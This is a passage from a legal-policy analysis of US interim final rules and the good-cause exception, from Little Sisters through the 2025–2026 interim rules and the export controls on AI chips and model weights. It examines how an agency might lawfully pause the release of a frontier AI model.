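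The Supreme Court let the rule take effect by five votes to four. It wrote only two sentences on good cause. The Secretary had found that issuing the rule before the winter flu season would significantly reduce infections, hospital admissions and deaths, and the majority accepted this as the "something specific" that lower courts demand. It also accepted that the agency had needed two months to prepare a 73-page rule. Because he had good cause, the Secretary could also consult state agencies during the later comment period, and he did not have to analyse the effect on small rural hospitals, a duty that applied only to rules that begin with a proposal.

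Justice Alito, writing for the four dissenters, thought the agency had waited far too long. Vaccines had been widely available for ten months, President Biden had announced the requirement on 9 September, and the rule gave facilities another month before the first deadline. Alito complained that the majority had set no limit on when an agency may "regulate first and listen later". The majority measured the delay from when the agency began work on the rule, while Alito measured it from when the agency could have begun. An AI agency would prefer the majority's approach, because under Alito's a developer could usually point to some earlier warning about what its models might do as evidence of delay.

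The decision helps agencies but settles little. The Court was only predicting who would win, on an emergency request, and it limited its remark about the two months to "this instance". The states lost again when the Eighth Circuit later cancelled the Missouri injunction. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and Klein, 2022) defended that ruling. The Secretary also had a statute that plainly let him protect patients in federally funded facilities. OSHA lost *NFIB v. OSHA* on the same day because the Court thought its statute did not give it the authority it claimed.

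Other agencies also cited the pandemic but lost in court. In October 2020 the Department of Homeland Security narrowed which jobs qualify for H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, and the Department of Labor raised the wages employers must pay those workers. Both departments argued that they had to act at once to protect American jobs from the economic damage of COVID-19. A federal court in California ruled against them that December in *Chamber of Commerce v. DHS*. The American Action Forum reports that the judge found the connection to the pandemic too weak. The departments had also waited nearly seven months after the President declared a national emergency, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the opinion cited earlier cases that agencies had lost after similar delays.

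In November 2020 the health department issued an interim rule on 50 of the drugs that cost Medicare most. It capped Medicare's payment for each drug at the lowest price in a group of 22 other countries. The department cited COVID-19, but a version of the rule had already spent five months under White House review as an ordinary proposal. The department could have taken comments during those months if it had published that proposal. In *Association of Community Cancer Centers v. Azar* (2020), a federal court in Maryland found no good cause. A Florida court also found no good cause in a 2021 case about federal restrictions on cruise ships.

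The pandemic was an emergency in all these cases, but the courts differed over how each rule related to it. The vaccination rule was meant to prevent infections that would happen within weeks if the agency waited. High drug prices and competition for skilled jobs existed before the virus, and the agencies could not easily show what harm a few months of comments would do. An AI agency would likewise need to show more than a general emergency. A developer's planned release date could serve as the deadline, as winter did for the Secretary, if the agency had evidence of what the model would do once released.

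### The Little Sisters decision

An agency that issues an interim rule without good cause may still take comments and publish a final rule before a court decides the case. Appeals courts long disagreed about whether this cured the mistake. *Interim Final Rules and the APA* (Nielsen 2023) describes four approaches. Some courts gave the late comments no weight, since agencies would otherwise have little reason to seek comments before issuing a rule. Others treated the late comments as a complete cure. A third group upheld the final rule if the agency had kept an "open mind", which they judged by its response to the comments. In a few cases involving the EPA, courts found the rule defective but left it in force and sent it back to the agency, which in effect gave the companies that had sued another chance to comment.

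The case that reached the Supreme Court, *Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter & Paul Home v. Pennsylvania*, was about contraception. The Affordable Care Act requires many employers' health plans to cover preventive care, and the government decided that this included contraceptives. Justice Thomas pointed out in his opinion that the government first imposed that requirement through interim final rules. In 2017 the Trump administration used two more interim rules to exempt employers with religious or moral objections, claiming good cause and inviting comments.

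Pennsylvania sued, and a federal district court blocked the interim rules, partly because it doubted that the government had good cause. The government appealed and meanwhile issued final rules that were almost identical. The Third Circuit ruled against the government again. It thought the departments had shown no real openness to the objections they received.

In July 2020 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Thomas, writing for five justices, compared what the departments had done with the steps in section 553 of the APA:

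- The interim rules gave the required notice. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter and Paul* quotes the Court as finding in them "all of the elements of a notice of proposed rulemaking". It did not matter that the document had a different title.
- The departments had asked for comments when they published the interim rules.
- The final rules included a statement of their basis and purpose, and the departments published them at least 30 days before they took effect.

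Thomas concluded that the final rules were valid. He rejected the open-mind test because the APA contains no such test, and the Court had held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that judges may not invent extra procedures for agencies.

He also relied on harmless error. The APA tells courts to consider whether a mistake was prejudicial, so a harmless mistake does not normally invalidate a rule. Even if the departments should have called the document a proposal, the states had not shown that the title harmed them. This is a milder use of harmless error than in *United States v. Johnson*, where the Fifth Circuit excused an interim rule that the Attorney General had enforced before considering any comments. In *Little Sisters*, the public could comment before the final rules appeared.

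Most of the later argument arose from a footnote in which the Court said it did not need to decide whether the departments had good cause in 2017, because their request for comments had already satisfied the APA.

### Whether good cause still matters

Read literally, the footnote would let any agency put any rule into effect immediately, as long as it asked for comments. In *Best Practices for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking* (2024), Squillace, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that Thomas apparently misread the APA, which has always required agencies to take comments before most rules take effect. Squillace finds it surprising that none of the other justices mentioned the problem. Nielsen also reads the decision as strongly implying that an agency does not need good cause if it later issues a final rule.

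But the states were asking the Court to strike down the final rules, and the Court could uphold those without approving the interim ones. The justices probably did not mean to abolish the good-cause requirement in a footnote. Eighteen months later, in *Biden v. Missouri*, all nine treated it as still in force. The majority examined the Secretary's evidence for good cause, and Thomas himself joined Alito's dissent, which said an agency must show good cause to skip advance comments. Neither side would have needed to discuss the Secretary's reasons if a request for comments were enough. The majority did not mention *Little Sisters*, however, so a government lawyer could still argue for the broader reading.

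The safer conclusion is that an agency needs good cause for as long as the interim rule is in force, but that a final rule that answers the comments will probably survive even if the interim rule was unlawful. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously says that courts are less likely to nullify a rule once the agency has answered comments and issued a final rule, and may dismiss the challenge as moot.

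One sensible reason for this result is that if a court struck down the final rule, the agency would have to seek comments again on a text the public had already discussed. Another is that the open-mind test was hard to apply fairly, because an agency that changes nothing may have considered every objection and found none persuasive.

Critics worry mainly about the period before the final rule. By the time comments arrive, companies have spent money to comply and officials have defended the policy in public, so both have a reason to keep the rule as it is. An agency may also skip advance comments and hope to finish the rule before a judge decides the case. This can fail, as it did in *Little Sisters*, where the district court blocked the interim rules soon after the government issued them and the exemptions remained blocked until the Supreme Court's decision.

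Nielsen suggests that lower courts can limit the damage without disobeying the Supreme Court. They can enforce the good-cause requirement against interim rules and review whether the final rule is arbitrary. An agency that copies its interim rule word for word and ignores a serious objection could fail the second test, whether or not its officials kept an open mind.

*Little Sisters* also gives agencies a reason to follow an interim rule with a final one, which the APA does not otherwise do. An agency that never issues a final rule, as happened with 64 of the 116 major interim rules after 2013, cannot use one to cure an earlier mistake.

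A final rule might come too late to protect a temporary hold on an AI model from legal challenge. Suppose an agency issued an interim rule in January setting up a hold procedure, used it in February to stop a release for 60 days, and published the final rule in December. *Little Sisters* would help the agency defend the procedure from December onwards, but the February hold would still depend on the January rule, much as the sex-offender prosecutions depended on the Attorney General's interim rule. If the agency had lacked good cause in January, the developer could argue that the hold was never valid.

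The agency might reply that the missing comments were harmless because it would have imposed the hold anyway. The government made a similar argument in *Biden v. Missouri*, saying that nobody could show harm from the lack of advance comments. The majority found good cause, so it did not need to address the argument. Justice Alito and the three justices who joined him rejected it. They thought the agency had to prove good cause, and they took the same strict view of harmless error as the Third Circuit in *Reynolds*.

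### What the Administrative Conference recommended

ACUS has tried to improve interim rules without waiting for the courts. Its Recommendation 95-4, from 1995, repeated its 1983 advice that agencies take comments after issuing such rules, and called on them to publish a response to significant comments. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies were still not doing this.

GAO therefore asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees rulemaking for the White House, to issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond to comments. OMB refused because it preferred to let each agency decide when and how fully to respond, given its own resources and priorities, and saw no compelling evidence that general guidance would help. GAO answered that a response need not require many resources, since an agency could post a short summary on the government's comment website. OMB has a point that some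 rules matter too little to deserve a follow-up, but that hardly applies to the 26 major rules for which GAO had found no response. GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

ACUS returned to the subject in December 2024 with Recommendation 2024-6, on public engagement in rules issued under the good-cause exemption. Squillace wrote the background report after interviewing officials at a dozen agencies, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. He proposed standardizing the definitions of interim and direct final rules and giving the public an opportunity to comment whenever an agency claims good cause. He doubted that Congress would amend the APA, so he suggested that the President or the Justice Department set the standards.

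Squillace also advised agencies not to claim good cause for major rules, as they had for 82 interim rules in the 12 years that GAO studied. A rule that allowed the government to delay frontier models could easily be major, because it could cost developers and their customers more than $100 million a year. An agency that followed his advice would therefore propose the rule for public comment before issuing it. But ACUS can only make recommendations, and an agency that feared the imminent release of a model might well claim good cause anyway and risk a court challenge.

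## 2025 and 2026: good cause used to repeal, delay and tighten rules

In December 2024 the Administrative Conference encouraged agencies to take more comments on urgent rules. Four months later President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations that they judged plainly unlawful without taking comments. His administration has also used interim rules to postpone pollution deadlines and to tighten the rules on foreign truck drivers and immigration appeals. Courts stopped some of these rules within weeks, but one reached its end without any judge deciding whether the agency had good cause.

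### The instruction to repeal without comment

In February 2025 the President ordered agencies to list regulations that might be unlawful. His memorandum of 9 April, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, told them to repeal regulations that were "facially unlawful" under ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*. Agencies were to skip public comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Cites Loper With New Instructions on Repealing “Unlawful Regulations”* (2025) called this instruction perhaps the most important and controversial part. *Deregulatory Steamroller*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the law requires the process the President had told agencies to skip.

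The White House relied on two of the three grounds for good cause. It argued that keeping and enforcing an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest. It also argued that public comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal, because they could not change the result.

The second argument is sound in some cases. Even Hart-Curran and Kranz, who criticize the policy, accept that an agency may not need to seek comments if a court has struck down the whole regulation or Congress has disapproved it. The memorandum went much further. It let an agency decide for itself that a regulation was unlawful, even if no court had ruled on that regulation and the decision the agency relied on was about something else. Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that *Loper Bright* concerns how courts interpret statutes and does not direct agencies to discard old rules. The Supreme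 Court also said that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions remain good law.

An agency that is right about a regulation's legal defect usually still has to choose how to fix it. It could repeal all or part of the regulation, or amend it to protect people who have relied on it, and comments could help it decide. The D.C. Circuit held in 1982 that an agency needs notice and comment even to rescind a rule it had issued defectively. But in February 2026 the same court excused an agency from fully explaining a change of position, because the court agreed that the law left the agency no discretion. The government could cite that ruling where only one outcome is lawful, but probably not where the agency has options.

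The public-interest argument is weaker because that ground mainly covers rules that advance notice would defeat, which is rarely true of a repeal. If an agency could skip notice and comment just because it believed a regulation was unlawful, it could avoid hearing from the people most likely to show that it was mistaken.

Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, told agencies what to look for under each of the ten decisions. Jeffrey Clark was then acting head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews rules for the White House. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* reports that the White House budget office issued further guidance in October 2025. The office told agencies to use interim final rules for these repeals and said they did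 not need detailed reasons or a factual record when the argument was purely legal. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reports that Clark's office gave itself at most 14 days to review such a repeal.

### How far agencies complied

According to Hart-Curran and Kranz, whose paper covers the period up to August 2026, few agencies have used the theory. Even the examples they found are unclear, because the agencies also gave other reasons. For instance, when the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its environmental review rules in February 2025, it also noted that the President had revoked the order that required it to issue them.

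Hart-Curran and Kranz also cite the Union of Concerned Scientists, which found that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules they issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That share is lower than GAO's estimates for 2003 to 2010. The figures may not be comparable, but they give little reason to think that agencies skipped notice and comment more often than before. The change is easier to see in the reasons agencies gave and the kinds of rule they issued.

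Some agencies justified skipping public comment by saying the President had ordered the change. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a rule on shower head water flow a week after he ordered it to, and gave no other explanation. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost all shower heads already met the old standard. A year later the National Marine Fisheries Service used a similar argument to lift a ban on commercial fishing in an Atlantic marine monument. Environmental groups have challenged that decision.

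In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled against agencies that had paused all federal permits for wind energy at the President's direction. The court held that this direction was not enough, and that the agencies also had to consider alternatives and the interests of people who had relied on the old policy. The case was about the agencies' reasoning rather than good cause, but a similar dispute could arise over AI. An agency that held back a model and gave the court no reason except the President's instruction would probably lose.

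### The driver's licence rule

On 29 September 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) issued an interim final rule on commercial driver's licences for people who live in the United States but have their permanent home abroad. States could previously license anyone in this group who had a valid work permit, or a foreign passport and a record of lawful entry. The rule limited the licences to holders of three types of visa. The agency said states could not check these drivers' foreign driving records, and that announcing the change in advance would cause a surge of applications.

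Drivers, unions and a county sued. On 13 November, in *Jorge Lujan v. FMCSA* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to stay the whole rule. The majority thought the agency probably lacked good cause. FMCSA had claimed an urgent danger to public safety, yet it conceded in the rule that it lacked enough rigorous evidence to "reliably demonstrate a measurable empirical relationship" between a driver's home country and safety. The majority also calculated from the agency's data that these drivers held about 5% of commercial licences but were involved in only about 0.2% of fatal crashes. Since FMCSA expected less experienced drivers to replace them, the rule might not have made the roads safer.

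Judge Henderson, dissenting, found a real weakness in that calculation, because the 0.2% came from five crashes that FMCSA had described as examples, without ever saying that there were no others. She also thought that the agency had good evidence of a surge, because the number of licences issued rose steadily after the agency announced new training requirements in June 2021 and nearly doubled in the month before the deadline. The government lacked this kind of evidence in *Tennessee Gas*, and the majority's short order did not discuss the licence figures. But they would show only that drivers would hurry to get licences. The agency still had to show that those drivers were dangerous, which it had admitted it could not do reliably.

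A statute also required FMCSA to consult the states first. FMCSA said in the rule that consultation was impracticable, but in court it argued instead that it had acted under a different section, which did not require consultation. The majority refused to consider the new argument because a court reviews the reasons an agency gave when it acted.

An AI agency should still state its doubts, even though FMCSA's own admission badly hurt its case. Honest reports on AI models nearly always include what the tests could not establish, and a court would be suspicious of one that left this out. FMCSA lost because it had little evidence to outweigh its admission. If an AI agency had solid results showing that a model made an attack much easier, it could admit that it did not know how likely an attack was.

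### Immigration appeals

The February 2026 rule on immigration appeals relied on exemptions other than good cause, and a district court cancelled most of it. The Justice Department may have avoided good cause because its main justification for the rule was a backlog that had grown from about 37,000 appeals to 203,000 over ten years, which would have been hard to present as a sudden emergency.

Under the rule, the Board of Immigration Appeals would have dismissed almost every appeal unless a majority of its members voted within 10 days of filing to hear it. Most people would also have had only 10 days to appeal instead of 30. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), Judge Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that most appeals would receive no meaningful consideration, because about 400 arrive every day. When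 the department proposed a milder version in 2020, it received 1,284 comments in 30 days.

The speed of the ruling matters more for a temporary hold. The department published the rule on 6 February. Legal aid groups sued on 26 February, and Moss ruled on 8 March, the day before the rule was due to take effect. The groups had asked only for a temporary stay, but Moss gave final judgment on the missing comments because it was a narrow legal question that did not depend on a large factual record. He also noted that the department might issue a final rule before the case ended, which could leave the court with no live dispute to decide.

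Moss left some parts of the rule in force, including tighter schedules for written arguments, because they could reasonably be considered procedural. Foretek (2026), in *Immigration Appeals Rule Challenge Put On Hold*, reports that the two sides then agreed to pause the case while the department revised the rule. The department appealed anyway in May. In June, Sury (2026) was still explaining to immigration lawyers which provisions applied, in *New BIA Procedural Rules*.

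### The cooking-appliance rule

The Biden administration had also tried to avoid advance comments. In 2023 the Department of Energy proposed efficiency standards for household stoves and ovens and met heavy opposition. In February 2024 it issued many of the same requirements as a direct final rule. It did not need good cause, because an energy statute allows such a rule when representatives of the relevant interests jointly recommend a standard. The department must then take comments for at least 110 days and withdraw the rule if an objection "may provide a reasonable basis" for doing so.

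Several states objected on the last day for comments. The department kept the rule and later argued that the states had sued too late because the 60-day limit for lawsuits started on publication. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in August 2026. Oldham (2026), in *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy*, pointed out that the deadline to sue would have passed 50 days before the comment period ended if the department were right. He read the limit as starting when the department rejected the states' objections.

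The states also won on the merits. The department had not included any state in the joint recommendation, although the statute names states among the relevant interests, and it had not considered whether the power supplies it required would break down more often. Oldham set the rule aside and sent it back to the department. Judge Haynes agreed only to send it back. The decision depends on the wording of the energy statute, so it offers little guidance on good cause. But it suggests that if Congress lets an agency act before hearing objections, a court may require the agency to consider them seriously afterward. The states waited almost two and a half years after publication for the ruling.

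### The steel-mill rule and mootness

In April 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set new limits on hazardous air pollution from steel mills, with several deadlines in 2025 and 2026. After the change of administration, the agency suspended the 2025 deadlines for 90 days. On 3 July 2025 it issued an interim final rule that moved most of the deadlines to 3 April 2027. EPA claimed that taking comments beforehand was impracticable because some deadlines were imminent and the mills could not meet them, but it invited comments afterwards.

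Five environmental groups sued, and on 28 July they asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the interim rule immediately or stay it. The rule was still in force on 3 December, when EPA answered the comments and issued a final rule with the same deadlines. The groups challenged that rule as well, and the court combined the cases. It heard argument in May 2026 and ruled on 17 July.

Judge Rao's opinion in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) dismissed the good-cause challenge as moot. She explained that when an agency has wrongly skipped public comment, the normal remedy is to let it repeat the process properly, and EPA had already done so. Even if EPA had lacked good cause in July, the groups had nothing to gain from cancelling the original rule, because an identical one had replaced it. She cited *Little Sisters* in support.

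The interim rule was therefore in effect for 153 days, from 3 July to 3 December 2025, without any ruling on whether EPA had good cause to issue it. The court's decision came 379 days after the interim rule appeared and left that question permanently unresolved. A challenge to another EPA interim rule, which postponed deadlines for methane and other pollution from oil and gas sites, ended the same way. EPA issued that rule on 31 July 2025 and replaced it 125 days later, on 3 December, and the D.C. Circuit then found the challenge moot.

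The groups' other main argument concerned the Clean Air Act's three-month limit on suspending a rule while EPA reconsiders it. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit had struck down a 20-month delay that EPA justified only by its need for more time. Rao held that the limit did not apply here because EPA had used its separate authority to set compliance deadlines and had given specific technical reasons. For instance, EPA had found that the cap on unplanned openings of pressure-release valves counted openings that the agency's original data had left out.

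The same problem could arise with a time limit on AI holds. A statute might allow a hold of at most 90 days, but the limit would achieve little if the agency could then use a broader safety power to keep the model off the market for two years. Rao did require separate evidence for the longer delay, so the second power did not provide an automatic extension. Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly barring the agency from using any other power to prolong a hold.

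### Whether a court can act in time

| Interim rule | Published | First event that stopped or replaced it | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration appeals | 6 February 2026 | Court cancelled the main parts, 8 March 2026 | 30 |
| Driver's licences | 29 September 2025 | Court granted a brief administrative stay, 10 November 2025, then a full stay three days later | 42 |
| Oil and gas deadlines | 31 July 2025 | EPA issued a final rule, 3 December 2025 | 125 |
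| Steel-mill deadlines | 3 July 2025 | EPA issued a final rule, 3 December 2025 | 153 |

These four cases are too few to show how fast courts usually act, but they suggest that a short hold could end before a judge reviews it. If the government had imposed a 30-day hold on a model the day it issued the licence rule, the hold would have ended 12 days before the court acted. A 60-day hold would have had only 18 days left.

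A developer could probably get to court faster than the truck drivers did, because it would be one company with experienced lawyers. It might sue on the first day. In the immigration case, Moss reached a final judgment ten days after the complaint, but he was deciding a question of law. If the developer argued that no statute allowed the hold, a judge might decide just as quickly. A dispute over whether the agency's tests showed a danger would take longer, especially if some of the results were secret.

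To get a stay, the developer would also have to show irreparable harm. The drivers could say that the rule threatened to destroy their businesses, but a large AI company could hardly say that about a month's delay. It might argue instead that it could never recover the lost sales from the government. The judges would weigh that harm against the risk to the public, and an agency with good evidence of danger would be in a much stronger position than FMCSA was.

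Without a stay, the hold would probably expire before any ruling. The developer could then argue that its case is not moot by citing *SEC v. Sloan*, which applied an exception for short orders that are likely to recur. Rao did not discuss that exception, and an expired hold differs from an interim rule that an agency has replaced after taking comments. A ruling under *Sloan* could protect the developer's next model, but it would come too late for the delayed launch.

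A developer that released its model despite the hold would be more likely to get a ruling if the government tried to punish it. As the sex-offender registration cases showed, a court could not easily call the dispute moot while a penalty depended on the hold. But the developer would be taking a serious risk, and if the agency was right about the model, the release would also put everyone else at risk.

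## 2018 to 2025: export controls on chips and model weights without prior comment

The government can restrict exports without first taking public comment or showing good cause for skipping it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country, and Congress has exempted nearly all of that work from the APA. The bureau has used this exemption to restrict AI chips since 2022. In January 2025 it also issued the first federal controls on AI model weights.

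### What the exemption removes

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have to propose a rule first, wait 30 days before it takes effect or find good cause for skipping those steps. The exemption also covers the APA's chapter on judicial review, so a company can't ask a court to set aside an export control as arbitrary. The main exception is for civil penalties, which the bureau can impose only after offering a hearing on the record.

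Congress had made a similar exemption in 1979. The National Academies noted that the 1979 Act was the only major export control statute to exempt Commerce's actions from the APA's judicial review provisions. But that Act, as printed in an older edition of the U.S. Code, also called for public comment before new controls took effect, where practicable. The 2018 Act has no such general clause. It requires the President to give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations and explain the changes. It also requires a comment period when the government identifies "emerging and foundational" technologies, but the bureau did not use that process for its chip rules.

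### Lawsuits that survive

A company can still argue that the bureau exceeded the powers Congress gave it. FedEx did so after Commerce claimed that carriers could be liable for illegal exports even if they didn't know what was in the packages. In *Federal Express Corporation v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the claim but required a plain violation of the statute, and FedEx lost. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese yarn maker argued that Commerce could not restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The same court refused an injunction because the Act did not clearly rule out such restrictions. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

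Companies can also bring constitutional claims. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy training site, under a statute that barred courts from reviewing his decision. The D.C. Circuit still held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint on speech, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

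An AI developer facing an export control would therefore be worse off in court than Vanda was against FDA. Vanda lost, but a judge examined whether the dog studies supported the hold. The developer could demand to see the evidence and argue that the Act doesn't cover its model, but it would have no ordinary way to argue that the government had misjudged the danger.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

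On 7 October 2022 the bureau released an interim final rule meant to keep China from buying or making the chips used to train advanced AI. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes it as a "chokepoint" strategy aimed at chips, chipmaking machines, their parts and design software. Limits on some chipmaking machines took effect that day, limits on Americans helping Chinese chip plants on 12 October, and the licence requirement for the chips themselves on 21 October. The bureau accepted comments until the end of January 2023, when all the main parts of the rule had been in force for three months.

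The rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 with two more interim final rules, which also answered comments on the first rule. It dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The A100 and A800 both perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. A second measure, performance per unit of chip area, stopped companies from getting round the limit by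 combining smaller chips. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries and relaxed the limits on Americans who work for companies based in allied countries.

These rules were due to take effect on 17 November 2023, 30 days after publication on the bureau's website. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips, which gave the company less than a week's notice.

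The bureau changed the chip rules in response to comments but never replaced the 2022 rule with an ordinary final rule. It issued corrections in April 2024. It then issued another interim rule in December 2024 and two more in January 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

### The AI diffusion rule

One of the January 2025 rules, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (usually called the AI diffusion rule), required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The terms were easy for the United States and 18 allies, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and others under arms embargoes faced a near-ban. The rule also created a category of controlled technology for model weights.

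The weights control applied to models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁶. Exporting a covered model's weights to any country would require a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse if the recipient was headquartered outside the 19 favoured countries. An exception let companies from those 19 countries keep weights in most other places if their data centres met strict security standards.

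The rule did not cover weights published for anyone to download, or closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, ties this comparison to widely used benchmarks. If somebody published a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that level would no longer need a licence. This was sensible as export policy, since restricting a model achieves little if a rival can download an equally capable one for free.

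*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the weights control largely symbolic. That goes too far, because a foreign government could still gain by stealing closed weights it couldn't download. But the criticism is fair if the aim is to delay a dangerous release, since the rule would not have stopped a normal product launch. A developer could have escaped the control by publishing the weights, which is the one kind of release nobody can reverse. And the security terms for approved data centres expressly did not prohibit letting customers use a model over the internet.

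The rule also applied to large closed models trained in other countries if the developer had used chips subject to US export law, as nearly all developers had. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would learn that the rule applied to them or obey it.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, or until January 2026 for some of the security terms. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the bureau explained that it was allowing time for study and comment before compliance began because the rule applied worldwide to a fast-changing industry. Comments were also due on 15 May, and the bureau received 67 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

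### Eighteen months to a formal rescission

The Trump administration took office a week after the rule came out. In April seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it, arguing that it would push other countries towards cheap Chinese alternatives, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

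Because a press release doesn't repeal a regulation, the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes one speaker who worried about having to defend an export years later by pointing to a notice on a website. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that some companies had been told they could still use the rule's licence exceptions, even though the department planned to abolish the rule.

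The department sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). A US official said the proposal had never got beyond an early draft (Tom's Hardware, *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*).

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule. In a legal decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that the blanket promise not to enforce it was also a rule. Commerce should therefore have sent the promise to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which gives legislators a fast way to cancel new rules. The Act still applies to export controls because the 2018 exemption doesn't mention it. But most courts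 read the Act as barring lawsuits over an agency's failure to comply with it, and Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking their exports against the diffusion rule. The government has five years to bring a penalty case, so a later administration could seek penalties for sales made while the rule wasn't being enforced.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, just over 18 months after the press release. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on publication and invites comments for 60 days. The new rule mainly restricts chips for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule deleted the category for model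 weights but kept a few of the diffusion rule's provisions on chips.

The government never enforced its first control on model weights. The rule was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the government restricted Anthropic's models through a private letter instead.

### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter requires the company that receives it to get a licence for a particular export. Part 744 of the export regulations (title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations) restricts exports according to who will use them and for what. The restricted uses include weapons of mass destruction, military uses in certain countries and some supercomputers. Several sections let the bureau "inform" a company, individually or by amending the regulations, that an export needs a licence because it carries an unacceptable risk of such a use. An official can give the notice orally if a signed letter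 follows within two working days.

The letter usually goes to the exporter and may name a product, a customer, a country or a combination. The company must stop those exports until it obtains a licence. It can appeal to the head of the bureau, but the requirement normally stays in force during the appeal. The regulations set no expiry date and, unlike the drug act, no deadline for deciding whether the restriction is still needed.

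The bureau doesn't publish these letters, because they apply only to the companies that receive them and may reveal business plans or what US intelligence knows about a foreign buyer. The public mostly learns of them when a listed company has to warn its investors. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed a letter requiring licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later the October rule imposed similar limits on the whole industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says such letters often precede broader public restrictions.

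The government sometimes changes export controls without issuing a public rule, even afterwards. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The industry learned of both decisions from Nvidia and had no opportunity to comment on either.

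### Deemed exports

Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. Under section 734.13 of the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa opened a file of controlled weights in a California office, that would count as an export to China. The rule doesn't apply to permanent US residents or people granted refugee status or asylum.

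AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and a strict control on weights could keep them from working on their employers' models. The diffusion rule avoided this by exempting permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States and the 18 allied countries.

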